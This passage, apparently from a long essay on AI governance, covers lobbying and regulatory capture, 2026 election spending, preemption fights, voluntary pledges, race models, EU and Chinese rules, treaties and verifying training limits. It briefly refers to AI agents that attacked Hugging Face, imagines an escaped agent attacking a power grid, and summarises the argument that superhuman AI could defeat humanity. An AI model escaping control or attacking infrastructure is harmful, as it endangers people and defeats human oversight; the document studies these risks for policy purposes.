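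The remaining requirements were close to what leading developers already did. In 2023, Anthropic had published its Responsible Scaling Policy, a plan for managing the risks of more capable models, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind later published similar plans. Some of the experts Wei and colleagues interviewed had worried that such policies would set the agenda for legislators. SB 53 made these plans mandatory, which stops companies from quietly abandoning them. But it also means the companies had a large part in deciding what the law would require of them.

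It is harder to say whether this was capture. Newsom signed 17 other bills on generative AI in the weeks around the veto, so he wasn't simply doing whatever the industry wanted. Some academics and Democratic members of Congress also opposed SB 1047 for their own reasons. The Hugging Face attack makes it easier to argue that the veto went against the public interest, since SB 53 probably didn't require OpenAI to report it. But nobody has shown that lobbying caused the veto. Newsom could have vetoed the bill because he sincerely thought it was badly designed or because he feared losing the industry's taxes.

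The companies also succeeded only in part. Illinois restored the independent audit in its own law less than two years later, and Wiener has since won a seat in Congress.

### Public opinion and the 2026 midterms

Stigler's theory depends on the public not paying attention, but many Americans now have strong opinions about AI. Gold (2025), in *Pro-AI super PAC launches first candidate ads*, reports that 80% of American adults told Gallup in 2025 that they wanted the government to maintain rules for AI safety and data security even if AI developed more slowly. She adds that the Pew Research Center found Republicans and Democrats almost equally likely to be more concerned than excited about AI. In NBC's November 2026 exit poll, two-thirds of voters said AI would do society more harm than good.

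People can easily favour safety rules in a survey, and the only sacrifice Gallup asked about was slower progress. Findings also differ on how much AI affects votes. In an exit poll cited in the Daily Caller News Foundation's *So Much For ‘Leading The Future’*, 56% of voters called AI and data centres "crucial" or "a major factor". Shortly before the election, HR NEWS (2026) reported in *AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms* that voters didn't rank AI high among the issues deciding their votes. People may give AI more weight when an interviewer brings it up, and some who mentioned data centres were probably thinking of their electricity bills.

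AI companies and investors on both sides of the regulation debate spent heavily on the 2026 midterms through super PACs, political committees that can spend unlimited amounts as long as they don't coordinate with candidates. Leading the Future wants light federal rules, and its donors include the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Public First wants stricter oversight, and Anthropic supplied half of the $80 million that Public First's political arm had raised, according to Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election*. NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* covers the results.

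| Network | Spending on the midterms | Candidates elected to Congress |
|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future | At least $54 million | 41 of 48 |
| Public First | More than $63 million | 10 of 17 |

Leading the Future's candidates won more often (85% against 59%), but many of them were running in safe seats and would probably have won without its money. Most of its candidates in competitive races lost, including Darline Graham, a Republican senator in South Carolina, which Donald Trump carried by 18 points in 2024. Reports of what the group's network and an allied committee spent on her range from about $2 million to $4.8 million, depending partly on which committees they count.

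The group's best-known success was the defeat of Alex Bores, who wrote New York's frontier AI law, in a Democratic primary for Congress in June. It spent $8 million against him. Public First spent $15 million to help him, so his opponents' money can't be the whole explanation for his loss, though Bores blamed AI "oligarchs". The spending may still have served as a warning to state legislators, who might decide not to propose an AI bill after seeing the advertisements. Such decisions wouldn't show up in election results.

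Public First's spending also means that some of the politicians most likely to write strict AI laws now owe part of their success to an AI company, so the industry is not simply fighting its regulators. Anthropic may sincerely want those laws, but it also has an interest in what they require.

Democrats won both chambers of Congress. Scripps News' *Washington faces new reality after Democratic wave victory* counted at least 228 House seats and 54 Senate seats for them on the morning after the vote, with several races undecided, and later counts were higher. Voters mostly cited high prices, the conflict with Iran and corruption, so the result shouldn't be read as a vote on AI. But in *Dems made Big Tech a foil — and they couldn’t stop winning*, Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler describe several winners who campaigned against data centres or the AI industry.

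Trump can still veto bills, and NPR's *Democrats win full control of Congress* (2026) quotes him promising to become "Mr. Veto". But committees can subpoena companies and hold hearings without his signature. In the short term, the new majorities will probably find it easier to expose what developers are doing than to pass laws about it.

### The fight over preemption

Companies can also lobby the federal government to preempt state laws they dislike, which means displacing them with federal law. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI laws from a budget bill, which suggests that the industry does not control Congress.

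In December 2025, Trump tried to limit state AI laws without Congress. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026) describes Executive Order 14365, which told the Attorney General to create a task force whose "sole responsibility" is to challenge state AI laws in court. The order also denied some federal broadband money to states with "onerous" laws. An executive order can't repeal a state law, so the task force has to persuade judges that a law conflicts with the Constitution or an existing federal statute. In July 2026, the FTC asked for comments on a proposed statement that federal rules may already preempt laws such as Colorado's AI Act. EPIC, a privacy group, replied that the FTC has no power to decide this.

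xAI and the Justice Department sued over Colorado's 2024 AI Act, and the state replaced the law before a court settled the dispute. The new law, which Governor Jared Polis signed in May 2026, requires companies to notify people about AI but, according to EPIC, drops many of the safety and testing duties. Polis had expressed doubts about the original law on the day he signed it, so he may have wanted to weaken it anyway. But lawsuits and threats to funding can change a state's law even if the federal government never wins in court.

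Congress returned to preemption in June 2026, when Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft called the Great American AI Act. The draft would have stopped states from regulating AI development for three years but let them regulate its use. Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026) reports that, in return, OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind would have had to undergo audits twice a year, and that House Democrats rejected the draft within hours. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that a safety group thought the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI.

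Doug Fiefia, a Republican state lawmaker from Utah, told a panel that "Three years is a lifetime in AI", as Keith (2026) reports in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*. At the long-run rate METR measured, the length of task that AI models can complete would double five or six times in that period.

Seven weeks after the draft, Obernolte and Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act, which would stop states from giving developers new duties on risk transparency, independent audits and incident reports. On 19 November, Trahan proposed turning this into a federal floor, which would let states keep any law that protects people more than the federal one. Officials or judges would still have to decide which law protects people more, and the answer wouldn't be obvious if, for example, federal law required two quick audits a year and a state required one thorough audit.

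The industry's strongest argument for a single national law is that companies can't easily follow 50 different ones. Matt Schruers, head of the tech trade group CCIA, pointed to laws that require companies to check users' ages while restricting the personal data they could use to do it. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports CCIA's estimate that preemption would save the federal government about $600 billion by 2035. Almost all of that is extra tax revenue the group expects from faster AI adoption, so the figure depends heavily on the group's assumptions. The argument about differing state laws is also weaker for frontier models, because New York has already brought its law close to California's.

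Governors of both parties asked Congress on 22 November to let states keep protecting consumers, workers and children, according to PYMNTS's *Governors Urge Congress to Preserve State Authority in National AI Framework*. They accepted that the federal government should oversee national risks from advanced AI. That division seems sensible if Congress passes a law on those risks, but if it only preempts the states, nobody would be regulating those risks.

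### Why companies ask for regulation

Some developers have asked for stricter rules. OpenAI, which opposed SB 1047, has since asked California to strengthen SB 53. Some in the industry backed SB 813, a California bill on private certifiers, perhaps because its first version would have protected them from some lawsuits.

In 1983, the economist Bruce Yandle described a pattern he called "bootleggers and Baptists". In the American South, Baptists supported bans on Sunday alcohol sales because they thought drinking was wrong, and bootleggers benefited because the bans closed their legal competitors for the day. A law can therefore help the public and a company at the same time. For example, Philip Morris supported the 2009 law that let the Food and Drug Administration regulate tobacco. Its smaller rivals called it the "Marlboro Monopoly Act", because limits on advertising make it harder to challenge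 the leading brand.

An AI law could also protect the leading developers from competition. If compliance costs every developer $50 million a year, a company with $20 billion in revenue spends 0.25% of it, while a start-up with $100 million spends half. SB 53 mostly avoids this problem through its revenue threshold. A licence that every developer needed would do much more to keep out newcomers.

FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson raised this suspicion in September 2026, after Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for developers to slow down together. Amodei wanted the government to waive competition law for some conversations about safety. "Regulation plus antitrust exemption sure sounds like moat-digging," Ferguson said, according to Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust*. He was criticizing the combination of the two requests, but The Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious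 of calls for AI antitrust exemptions* also quotes him describing the rules that companies want as barriers to entry. Ferguson was giving his personal opinion and didn't name Anthropic. Aidan Gomez, a co-founder of the smaller AI company Cohere, made a similar complaint about established companies writing the rules.

*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) opposes a central AI regulator, but argues that technology companies have rarely lobbied in recent decades for rules to keep out competitors. It argues there is a greater risk that other groups, such as lawyers, doctors and universities, would use a regulator to protect their own jobs from AI.

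Companies may also have better reasons to want rules. A developer that spends an extra month on testing can lose customers to a rival that doesn't, so it has more to gain from a law that makes everyone test. It may also want to avoid a scandal caused by a careless competitor. A former congressional staffer described another motive to Wei and colleagues, which is to make a company's existing practices law so that it pays nothing extra while its competitors have to catch up.

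Legislators can look at what each clause does without determining the motives behind it, which are hard to establish. A duty to report incidents gives the public information no matter who asked for the duty, while protection from lawsuits mostly benefits the companies that qualify. Comparing companies' public and private statements is also useful, since Wei and colleagues note that many supporters of regulation are much less supportive in private.

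### Promises that companies can withdraw

Companies sometimes restrain themselves without a law. In the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic promised to pause training if its models became too dangerous for its safeguards. It dropped that pledge in February 2026, and under the new version it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. The change is understandable for a company that thinks less careful rivals would overtake it, but voters and legislators had no say in it.

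OpenAI paused some of its training for two weeks in the summer of 2026, after the Hugging Face attack, and delayed its largest planned training run until late August. Anthropic also suspended some of its riskier training for several weeks. These pauses delayed the companies in a competitive market, so they were more than publicity, and they may have made the models safer sooner than any court could have. But the companies themselves decided what to pause, how long to pause it, and what counted as safe enough to resume.

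President Trump announced the White House Accord of September 2026 beside the heads of leading AI companies, promising "tremendous self-policing" that would be morally rather than legally binding. In an interview published by WBOI as *Former federal regulator says existing laws already apply to AI* (2026), former FTC chair Lina Khan called the commitments "laughably toothless".

| Restraint | Who decided on it | Who can end it | Penalty for breaking it |
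|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's pause pledge | Anthropic | Anthropic, which did | None in the policy itself |
| The training pauses of 2026 | OpenAI and Anthropic | The same companies | None |
| White House Accord | The president and company executives | Any company that signed | None |
| SB 53 | California's legislature and governor | The legislature, or Congress through preemption | Up to $1 million per violation |

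In *Slippery slop*, Khan expands on her objection by comparing the accord to the self-governance projects that Meta began around 2018. She thinks Meta meant those projects mainly to keep the government away, and says jury trials later revealed that the company had hidden evidence of serious harm to children. She wants officials to enforce existing law against AI companies while Congress considers compulsory testing and independent supervision. Khan has long criticized large technology companies, but even one bad precedent shows why the public shouldn't have to trust such promises.

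A voluntary promise can have legal force. If a company falsely tells the public that independent auditors check its models, a state can sue it for deceiving people, as California has done over OpenAI's statements about its tests. A specific promise is much easier for a judge to enforce than a promise to be responsible.

Voluntary restraint also has a legal problem. According to Mondaq, each company is free to slow down alone, but an agreement between competitors to slow down together could raise concerns under competition law because it might limit what they produce. A statute that made every developer pause under the same conditions would avoid this problem, since the companies would be obeying the law rather than making an agreement with each other. It would also remove Anthropic's reason for dropping its pledge, at least with respect to its American competitors.

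## Competition between states and international agreements

An American law that required every developer to slow down would not bind developers in China. Opponents of regulation conclude that a democracy that restrains its own companies gives the lead to a country that doesn't. President Trump is focused on beating China and, according to Mondaq, has called warnings about AI a hoax. His treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, argues that American labs must stay ahead because their lead is the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

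This objection depends on safety rules slowing a country down a lot. Some rules, such as the duty to publish a safety framework, cause very little delay. Bessent also said that China was "probably many years behind" in building its own chips. If he is right, the United States could presumably spend an extra month on testing without losing its lead. The objection is stronger against strict rules, or if the lead is only a few months.

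### A game between two states

Suppose two states each decide whether to restrain their developers or let them race. If both restrain them, each state gets a benefit of 6. If both let them race, each gets 3, because they take more risks and neither gains a lead. If only one lets them race, that state gets 8 and the other gets 1.

Racing is then the better choice whatever the other state does. A state that races gets 8 instead of 6 if the other holds back, and 3 instead of 1 if the other races too. But if both race, each gets 3 instead of the 6 it would get if both held back. This is a prisoner's dilemma, like the one Salib and Goldstein describe between humans and AI systems.

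The table shows how one state's payoffs change if racing brings a penalty of 3, or if it may cause a disaster that lowers each state's payoff by 30.

| Situation | If the other state restrains | If the other state races | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty and no disaster | Restrain: 6, race: 8 | Restrain: 1, race: 3 | Race |
| Penalty of 3 for racing | Restrain: 6, race: 5 | Restrain: 1, race: 0 | Restrain |
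| Each racing state adds 10 percentage points to the risk of disaster | Restrain: 6, race: 5 | Restrain: −2, race: −3 | Restrain |
| The risk is 10% if anyone races, and a second racer adds nothing | Restrain: 6, race: 5 | Restrain: −2, race: 0 | Do what the other state does |

Racing raises a state's payoff by 2, so restraint is the better choice if the penalty for racing is above 2 and certain to be imposed. If a state expects to get caught only half the time, a penalty of 3 lowers its payoff by only 1.5 on average, and racing is again the better choice. No court can fine China or the United States as it would a company, so the penalty would have to be something like lost trade.

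Fear of disaster can deter states from racing without any penalty, but only if both governments share it. If one of them thinks that racing adds just 2 percentage points to the risk, it expects to lose 0.6 and will race. In the last row, one careless developer anywhere is enough to cause the disaster. Each state would then prefer to restrain its developers if it could trust the other to do the same, so reliable inspections might be enough to keep both from racing.

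These payoffs are invented, and real governments don't know theirs. Governments also make such choices repeatedly, which helps cooperation because a state that breaks an agreement this year can lose the other's cooperation next year. That risk matters much less if the first country to build a very powerful AI system wins permanently.

### Racing to the precipice

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, modelled a race that ends in this way. The teams in it could be companies or states, and the model has five variables:

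- *n* is the number of teams.
- *c* is a team's capability, a random number between 0 and *µ*.
- *µ* measures how much capability matters compared with cutting corners.
- *s* is the level of precautions a team chooses, from 0 (none) to 1 (complete safety).
- *e* is enmity, from 0 (a team doesn't mind who wins) to 1 (a rival's success is as bad as a disaster).

The team with the highest *c* − *s* builds the AI first. With probability *s* its project succeeds, which is worth 1 to the winner and 1 − *e* to every other team. Otherwise there is a disaster, which is worth 0 to everyone.

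If no team knows anyone's capability, including its own, each has a 1/*n* chance of winning. Cutting precautions by a small amount *ε* raises that chance by *ε*/*µ*, and winning is worth *se* more than losing. But the cut also adds *ε* to the risk of disaster in the 1/*n* of cases where the team would have won anyway. The gain and the loss balance when *s* = *µ*/(*en*), so the chance of disaster is 1 − *µ*/(*en*), or zero if *µ* is at least *en*.

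The paper also gives formulas for teams that know more. With *µ* = 2 and *e* = 1, they produce these chances of disaster:

| What the teams know | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% |
| Only their own capability | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's capability | 42% | 67% |

Having more teams usually increases the danger, except when teams know only their own capability and capability matters a great deal. This is because weak teams are the ones that cut corners, and with many teams the winner is unlikely to be weak.

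Knowing rivals' capabilities makes the race more dangerous because a leader who sees a rival close behind has a reason to take risks. When everyone's capability is public, the leader lowers its precautions until the runner-up no longer finds it worthwhile to compete. If the leader is ahead by 0.3 and enmity is 1, it chooses precautions of 0.3 and runs a 70% risk of disaster. For five teams with no knowledge of capabilities, reducing enmity from 1 to 0.5 cuts the risk from 60% to 20%.

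This result complicates the case for more transparency between rival states. But the model deals with knowledge of capabilities, while an agreement depends mostly on knowledge of precautions. Armstrong and colleagues suggest that friendlier teams could agree to take fewer risks than they would in an uncontrolled race.

The model leaves out much of what governments can do. It has no regulator, each team chooses its precautions only once, and every team feels the same enmity. A reader of the LessWrong page *AI arms race* suggested adding a regulator. Another comment there was that precautions may partly help a team win, since a system has to be reasonably safe to work in the real world.

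In *To Regulate or Not* (2020), The Anh Han and colleagues asked when a race needs regulation. In their evolutionary model, teams copy whichever strategy is doing well. Reckless teams work *s* times as fast as careful ones but have a probability *p* of losing everything in a disaster. In a short race for a large prize, teams do better on average by all being careful when *p* is above 1 − 1/*s*, but care spreads by itself only when *p* is above 1 − 1/(3*s*).

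If reckless teams are 1.5 times as fast as careful ones, the risk thresholds are 33% and 78%. Between them, everyone would be better off being careful but recklessness spreads, so a regulator is needed. Competing states have no regulator that could restrain every team. Below 33%, compulsory caution would do the teams more harm than good. That result assumes that a disaster harms only the team that causes it. If a disaster harmed everyone, regulation would make sense at much lower risks.

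### The Brussels effect

Large markets can export their rules, which works against the pressure to race. The legal scholar Anu Bradford named this the Brussels effect. The EU has about 450 million fairly rich consumers, and companies based anywhere must follow EU rules to sell to them. If making one product for the whole world costs less than making two, companies follow those rules everywhere. Apple replaced the iPhone's charging port worldwide in 2023, shortly before the EU required a common charger. Companies that already comply also have less reason to oppose similar laws at home.

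Business Today's *EU's AI Act goes live* describes the AI Act as an attempt to set an international standard, like the one the EU's data protection law set for privacy. The Loop's *What the Council of Europe's new treaty tells us* finds that the Council of Europe's AI treaty shares the Act's risk-based approach.

The Brussels effect, in which companies follow EU rules worldwide, should apply well to frontier models because they are so expensive to train that a developer is unlikely to train a separate one for Europe. Precautions it takes during training would therefore protect people elsewhere too. But a developer can easily withhold a product from Europe, as Meta did in 2024 with the image-reading versions of its Llama 3.2 models. The effect is also weak for military systems and for models that a company never sells.

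Europe's threat to exclude a developer is weaker when Europeans need its models. Hürriyet Daily News' *EU leaders to discuss AI at summit next week* (2026) reports that the two-week American cutoff of Anthropic's strongest models in June left Europeans alarmed about their dependence. EU leaders put "AI sovereignty" on the agenda of a November summit in Dublin. Mistral, the leading European developer, still trails its American and Chinese rivals.

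Washington can also retaliate. Bloomberg reports that the planned EU cases against OpenAI and Anthropic could raise tensions with the United States, since Trump accuses the EU of using its technology laws to target American companies. In September 2025, after the Commission fined Google €2.95 billion, he threatened a trade investigation that could have led to tariffs. The EU sold the United States roughly €530 billion of goods in 2024. At that level of trade, each additional percentage point of tariffs would cost about €5 billion a year, far more than the Commission could fine a company with $20 billion in turnover. European governments would know that their carmakers might pay for a penalty on an American AI company.

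### China's rules and governments that use AI

China had binding AI rules before the EU did, though people who warn that regulation would hand China the lead often portray it as a country without rules. Since March 2022, companies have had to register influential recommendation algorithms and let users turn off personalised recommendations. Under the same rules, delivery platforms must protect the pay and rest of workers whose jobs their algorithms schedule. Later rules cover deepfakes and generative AI. But the generative AI rules don't apply to models that a company hasn't offered to the public in China, so they would probably not have covered a test like OpenAI's.

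Undemocratic supervision can also restrain companies. In November 2020, Chinese regulators stopped the financial company Ant Group from selling about $35 billion of shares two days before trading was due to begin. No American regulator could easily act that fast against such a large company. But Ant's founder, Jack Ma, had just criticised the regulators in a speech, so outsiders couldn't tell whether the regulators were managing a financial risk or punishing a critic.

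Autocratic governments may also be less likely to hear bad news. In January 2020, police in Wuhan reprimanded the doctor Li Wenliang for warning colleagues about a new virus. An engineer who noticed dangerous behaviour in a model the government was proud of might likewise have to choose between staying silent and risking punishment. Democracies hide mistakes too, but Hugging Face could publish news of the July attack without asking anyone's permission.

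In a chapter of *Current and Future Approaches to AI Governance* (Voeneky, Kellmeyer and colleagues, 2022), the philosopher Mathias Risse discusses the longer-term danger that AI could make autocracy easier to run. He draws on the political scientist David Stasavage, who argues that early rulers shared power partly because they needed their subjects' help. A king who didn't know what people owned couldn't tax them without some cooperation. Better maps and measurements gave officials that information and so strengthened autocracy. AI could have the same effect by improving surveillance, although Stasavage thinks established democracies are less vulnerable.

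A democratic government can also misuse AI, and the main AI laws largely exempt its military and intelligence work. For years the National Security Agency secretly collected records of most Americans' phone calls. A special court had approved this and some members of Congress knew, but the public found out only when Edward Snowden, a contractor, leaked documents in 2013. Two years later an appeals court ruled that the programme was illegal, and Congress ended it. Democratic supervision stopped the programme, but only after someone broke the law to reveal it. AI makes this kind of misuse more serious, because a model can transcribe and summarise millions of calls, far more than an agency could ever have hired people to listen to.

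The NSA also has a conflict of interest. It tests American frontier models for hacking ability under Trump's executive order, but it breaks into foreign computers itself, so it might be reluctant to restrict a model it would like to use.

One remedy is to have separate bodies supervise governments. The European Data Protection Supervisor, which is independent of the Commission, checks how EU institutions use AI. On 12 November 2026 the European Parliament voted by 405 to 133 for more parliamentary scrutiny of AI in public administration, according to The Brussels Times' *MEPs push for stricter AI oversight in European democracy and governance*. Parliament also proposed an "AI observatory" to help its committees, but wants it to be "budget-neutral", so it may have few staff.

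### Treaties and talks so far

GPPi's *Global AI Regulation at a Time of Transformation* (2026) argues that countries can't regulate AI effectively on their own because its markets and risks cross borders. The only binding international treaty on AI is the Council of Europe's convention, which isn't in force. According to the Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights*, it had 21 signatories in October 2026, including the United States, Britain and Japan, but only the EU had ratified it. A Council of Europe leaflet says all G7 members have signed, but France, Germany and Italy are covered only by the EU's signature. China and Russia have not signed.

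The convention needs five ratifications, at least three of them from member states of the Council of Europe. The EU isn't a member, so it doesn't count toward those three, and no member state has ratified yet. Portfolio's *Aláírni könnyű, betartani már nehezebb* (2026), a Hungarian article, explains that signing is an easy way for governments to show support, whereas ratifying can require a vote in parliament and new laws. Signatories already have a duty not to defeat the treaty's purpose, however. The international lawyer Mujib Jimoh calls the result "expressive hard law", meaning a treaty that is binding in form but so far works mostly as a signal.

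Even once in force, the convention would do little about an arms race. It has an exemption for national security and, as the Council of Europe explains, doesn't apply to national defence. It also excludes research and development, unless testing could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. Representatives of the member governments would meet to review how well those governments were carrying it out, but could only make recommendations.

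The United Nations has broader membership and even less power. In August 2025 the General Assembly created a scientific panel on AI and a yearly Global Dialogue on AI Governance, as dpa-AFX's *UN Pushing For Global Consensus On Setting The Rules For AI* (2026) recounts. The panel published a preliminary report on 1 July 2026, just before the first dialogue in Geneva. The panel warned, according to Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026), that governments need evidence to act but that it may be too late by the time the evidence is clear, which is Collingridge's dilemma again. The Center on International Cooperation's *Connecting the IISP-AI to the Second Global Dialogue on AI* (2026) urges the organisers of the next dialogue to build on the panel's work.

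In September the UN's AI panel issued a brief on the Hugging Face attack. Hindustan Times' *UN panel raises questions about the way AI models are currently trained* reports that the panel wants governments to treat AI safety as a matter of collective security, since a failure in one company can quickly spread across borders. The panel also warned that stopping the attack did not prove that people can reliably control agents. The same day, 22 countries led by Finland and Norway declared that AI must remain under human control. dpa-AFX's *UN Panel Calls For Stronger Safeguards As AI Agents Advance* reports that the UN's secretary-general, António Guterres, noted a call to explore an institution that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when AI reaches dangerous thresholds. The panel can't inspect anyone, and the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape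 Global Governance* argues that its influence will depend on keeping its scientists independent while giving governments advice they can use.

The most important talks for the AI race are between the United States and China. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reported in September that the two countries would hold their first "Super Intelligence Dialogue" by November. According to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), Bessent said before leaving for China that the two sides would share methods for testing advanced models before release and had agreed on a direct channel for reporting serious incidents.

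Trump and President Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent afterwards told CNBC they had agreed that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, but in the same interview he spoke only of "major" military actions, which is a much narrower promise. An AI system that picks targets for a single drone might break the broader promise but not the narrower one. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) quotes China's state news agency as reporting that Xi wanted the countries to ensure AI "remains under human control", which is vaguer still.

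Three days before the meeting, the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent in other countries. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* lists chips among the disputes still open. The Daily Jagran's *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'* (2026) reports that Trump also told other leaders at the summit that the US opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI. He and Xi are due to meet again in Miami in December. Despite this rivalry, an incident channel could prevent a dangerous misunderstanding, for example if an escaped American AI agent attacked a Chinese power company and Beijing took it for an act of war.

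### What a binding agreement would have to verify

In the two-state game, a penalty deters cheating only if the cheating is likely to be detected. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 had no inspections, and the Soviet Union signed it and then secretly expanded its weapons programme.

A promise to develop AI safely is too vague to inspect, but a limit on training is more practical because large training runs need a lot of hardware. An Nvidia H100, a common AI chip, can do about 4 × 10^14 useful operations per second in training. A run of 10^26 operations, SB 53's threshold, would take 29,000 of these chips 100 days and use about as much electricity as a small town. Inspectors could look for the data centre by satellite and trace the chips from the few factories that make them.

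They would also have to know what the chips were doing. Yonadav Shavit proposed in *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023) that chips save occasional snapshots of the model they are training. Inspectors could compare the snapshots with the developer's records to see whether it had hidden a run. They wouldn't need to check every chip. If a state used 1% of its registered chips for forbidden training and inspectors checked *k* chips at random, their chance of finding at least one would be

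1 − 0.99^*k*

With 300 checks, the chance is about 95%. In a country with three million chips, 1% would be just enough for the 100-day run. But random checks can't find chips that aren't on the register, so a secret data centre is the bigger problem. The limit would also have to fall as training became more efficient, so inspectors would have to look for smaller sites.

An agreement might cover more than training. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were already trained, so inspectors would also need access to internal tests and some way to confirm that nobody had stolen or copied a dangerous model. Governments will resist letting a rival inspect their best systems. Inspections could also make the race more dangerous if they revealed how close it was, as in the model by Armstrong and colleagues. Inspectors should therefore report only whether a developer kept to the limits, if they can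 find that out without learning much else.

A promise to keep humans involved in military decisions is harder to verify. A drone looks the same from the outside whether a soldier or a program chose its target, and an army could switch from the soldier to the program with a software update after the inspectors left.

The parties would also need to agree on a penalty. The United States could offer China chips in return for inspections and withhold them if China cheated. That threat is becoming weaker. Bessent said that China has ordered few of the chips it may still buy and is building its own. American politics is another obstacle, because a formal treaty needs the support of two-thirds of the Senate.

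### The case for an international halt

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute think that only an international halt would be enough. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), they argue that developers grow AI systems through training and don't understand what goals those systems will have. A system much more capable than humans would probably have goals incompatible with our survival, and would be able to achieve them. Yudkowsky and Soares add that engineers usually learn from failures, but couldn't in this case because the first serious failure would kill everyone.

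If that is right, a careful national law only changes which country the disaster starts in. Yudkowsky and Soares want states to stop the development of more capable AI everywhere and to put large collections of chips under international monitoring. They suggest that nobody should have more than eight of the best 2024 chips without being monitored. Eight H100s would take about a thousand years to complete a training run of 10^26 operations. They also accept that states might have to destroy an illegal data centre if diplomacy failed.

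They may be too confident, since their conclusion depends on training almost certainly producing the wrong goals, on nobody noticing in time and on the system being able to defeat all of humanity. Narayanan and Kapoor, who expect AI to spread slowly, would reject much of this. Enforcing a halt also has dangers, since bombing a data centre in a nuclear-armed country could start the kind of catastrophe the halt was meant to prevent. But people who think the chance of extinction is only a few per cent may still favour a halt, because the loss would be so large and permanent.

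National supervision would be useful even if Yudkowsky and Soares are right. A government can't promise that nobody on its territory will train a forbidden model unless it knows who has the chips and can inspect them. Countries that accept nuclear inspections likewise have to keep accounts of their nuclear material for international inspectors to check. Yudkowsky and Soares could answer that these institutions take years to build and that modest laws may make people feel safe enough to stop there. That worry is reasonable, but a halt would need the same chip registers and inspectors, and hardly any country has begun to set them up.
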